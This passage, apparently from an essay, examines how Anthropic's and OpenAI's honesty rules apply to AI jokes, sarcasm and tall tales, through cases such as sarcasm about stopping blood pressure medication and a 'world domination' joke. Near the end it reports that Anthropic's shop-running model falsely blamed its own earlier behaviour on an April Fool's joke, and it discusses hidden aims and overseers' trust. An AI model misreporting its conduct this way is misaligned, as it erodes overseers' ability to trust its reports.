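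This condition makes the exemption depend on common ground, which a listener can lack without believing anything false about the subject. The readers who took "You eat so healthily!" for a misunderstanding knew that fried chicken isn't healthy. Their only mistake was thinking that the AI had misread the message. On Anthropic's definition, the remark wouldn't count as performative for those readers, because they didn't know that the praise wasn't the AI's actual view.

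A joke that the listener takes seriously wouldn't clearly count as dishonest. Anthropic defines deception as attempting to create false beliefs that someone hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. A model that expected a laugh made no such attempt. It misjudged the listener, which is neither a lie nor a permitted performance. The honesty rules apply again as soon as the model notices the mistake, because letting the false belief stand would take advantage of it.

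A joke that is exempt from Anthropic's honesty rules can still break its separate rules on harm if the content is cruel or dangerous. Anthropic also generally holds a model to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to say, so an assistant has less latitude when it volunteers a joke than when a user requests one.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is now organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about." Under this reading, the assistant has plenty of room to tell an absurd story about a walrus with a mortgage, which misstates none of those things,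 but less room to joke that it has already sent the user's email.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deleted material included sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. The change leaves the model to judge more for itself what humor a particular user will enjoy. Care, another of the five values, requires the model to follow relevant social and professional norms, so even when a user likes sarcasm, the model must consider whether it suits the occasion.

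Both companies let customers shape the assistant's personality. Anthropic allows a business to give Claude a different name and character, provided that Claude doesn't claim to be human when someone "directly and sincerely" asks. OpenAI lets developers and users direct the model within limits it sets. Users can recognize jokes more easily when they have chosen the personality, since someone who asked for a cynical assistant will expect cynical remarks. But someone who encounters a wisecracking assistant on a bank's website didn't choose it and may not realize that the bank wanted it to be funny.

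These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always match the document, and OpenAI says much the same about its own models.

### A tall tale on request

Suppose a user asks for a tall tale about their grandfather's fishing, and the assistant writes that he once landed a pike so big that the lake dropped a foot. This is the easiest case under both sets of rules. Anthropic's exemption applies because the user asked for invention and knows the story is made up. OpenAI's model is supposed to serve the user's intent, and the story does that.

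The user may still be unsure which details are invented. If the tale mentions in passing that pike can live for a century, the user could take that for a real fact included to make the story more convincing. Listeners to human storytellers have the same trouble, but they don't usually rely on the storyteller for factual information as well. The assistant has to judge which details the user will recognize as part of the joke. Outlandish details are safe, but plausible ones may need a note or a more obvious exaggeration.

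If the user then asks, "Do pike really live that long?", the assistant's answer is no longer part of the performance. Anthropic makes a similar point about tarot. Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is speaking within tarot's framework and the user can ask directly what Claude thinks of tarot. A joking assistant needs to recognize a sincere question even when the user asks it playfully.

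### Sarcasm in a medical answer

Suppose a user writes, "I feel fine, so I've stopped taking my blood pressure pills," and the assistant replies, "Great idea. Blood pressure is famous for sorting itself out." This reply has the same form as the one about fried chicken, and a doctor's friend would recognize the sarcasm at once.

Readers can tell that "You eat so healthily!" is sarcastic when it is said about fried chicken, because everybody knows fried chicken is unhealthy. But a patient who has stopped taking pills because they feel fine may not know that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A sarcastic answer from an assistant works only if the patient already knows what the answer is meant to tell them. Sarcasm is therefore riskiest with people who lack the relevant knowledge, who are also the most likely to ask.

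Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose the message says the user has stopped taking their medication, and Claude replies with sarcastic approval. If 98 percent of users recognized the sarcasm, 980 people would be briefly amused and 20 would be encouraged to stay off their medication. The same odds would be fine for a sarcastic film recommendation, because the worst outcome is a dull evening. A model that is 98 percent sure of being understood should therefore joke about the film but not about the medication.

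The reply would also be poor by OpenAI's earlier standards. In an example about someone who gets dizzy on standing up, OpenAI (2025) approves an answer that lists possible causes and explains when to see a doctor, and rejects one that only gives a diagnosis. The sarcastic reply gives the patient neither an explanation nor a next step, so it would be a bad answer even if every patient understood it.

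The assistant could keep some of the humor by explaining the joke immediately, as Grok did with its joke instructions for making cocaine. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* describes exceptions to a strict personal rule of honesty, including a "short window" in which a good joke requires a falsehood. In a chat, the assistant has to correct the falsehood within the same message, because the patient may close the app after reading it.

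### A joke about the assistant's own aims

Suppose someone asks an assistant what it does between conversations, and it replies, "Planning world domination, mostly. Tuesdays are for laundry." Most people have heard jokes like this and won't be alarmed. But they can't reject the literal meaning as they can with praise for fried chicken, because they have no independent knowledge of the model's goals, so they have to rely on the line about laundry to tell that the reply is a joke.

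Suppose this user takes the reply seriously and asks, "Do you actually want that?" The question calls for a sincere answer. Anthropic wants Claude never to create a false impression of itself, and OpenAI wants its model to be truthful about its uncertainty. The assistant can honestly say that the line was a joke, but it should be more careful about adding that it has no hidden aims, since a model may not be able to report reliably on what its training has produced. The model that ran Anthropic's shop falsely blamed its own earlier behavior on an April Fool's joke.

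Other users will take the remark seriously and never ask about it. One of OpenAI's 2025 examples concerns a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it agrees and suggests hidden microphones. A user like this might take a joke about world domination as a confession. If they only ask casually what the assistant does all day, their question may not reveal their condition, so sometimes the assistant can't know that they differ from the thousands of users who laughed.

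According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec a model should make its actions easy to understand and report any evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers didn't intend. If a model regularly jokes about secret plans, developers who read its output have to decide each time whether a remark is a joke or a report, and they may start to assume that it is a joke. They can ask the model the user's follow-up question themselves, but they also need to compare its answer with what it has been doing.
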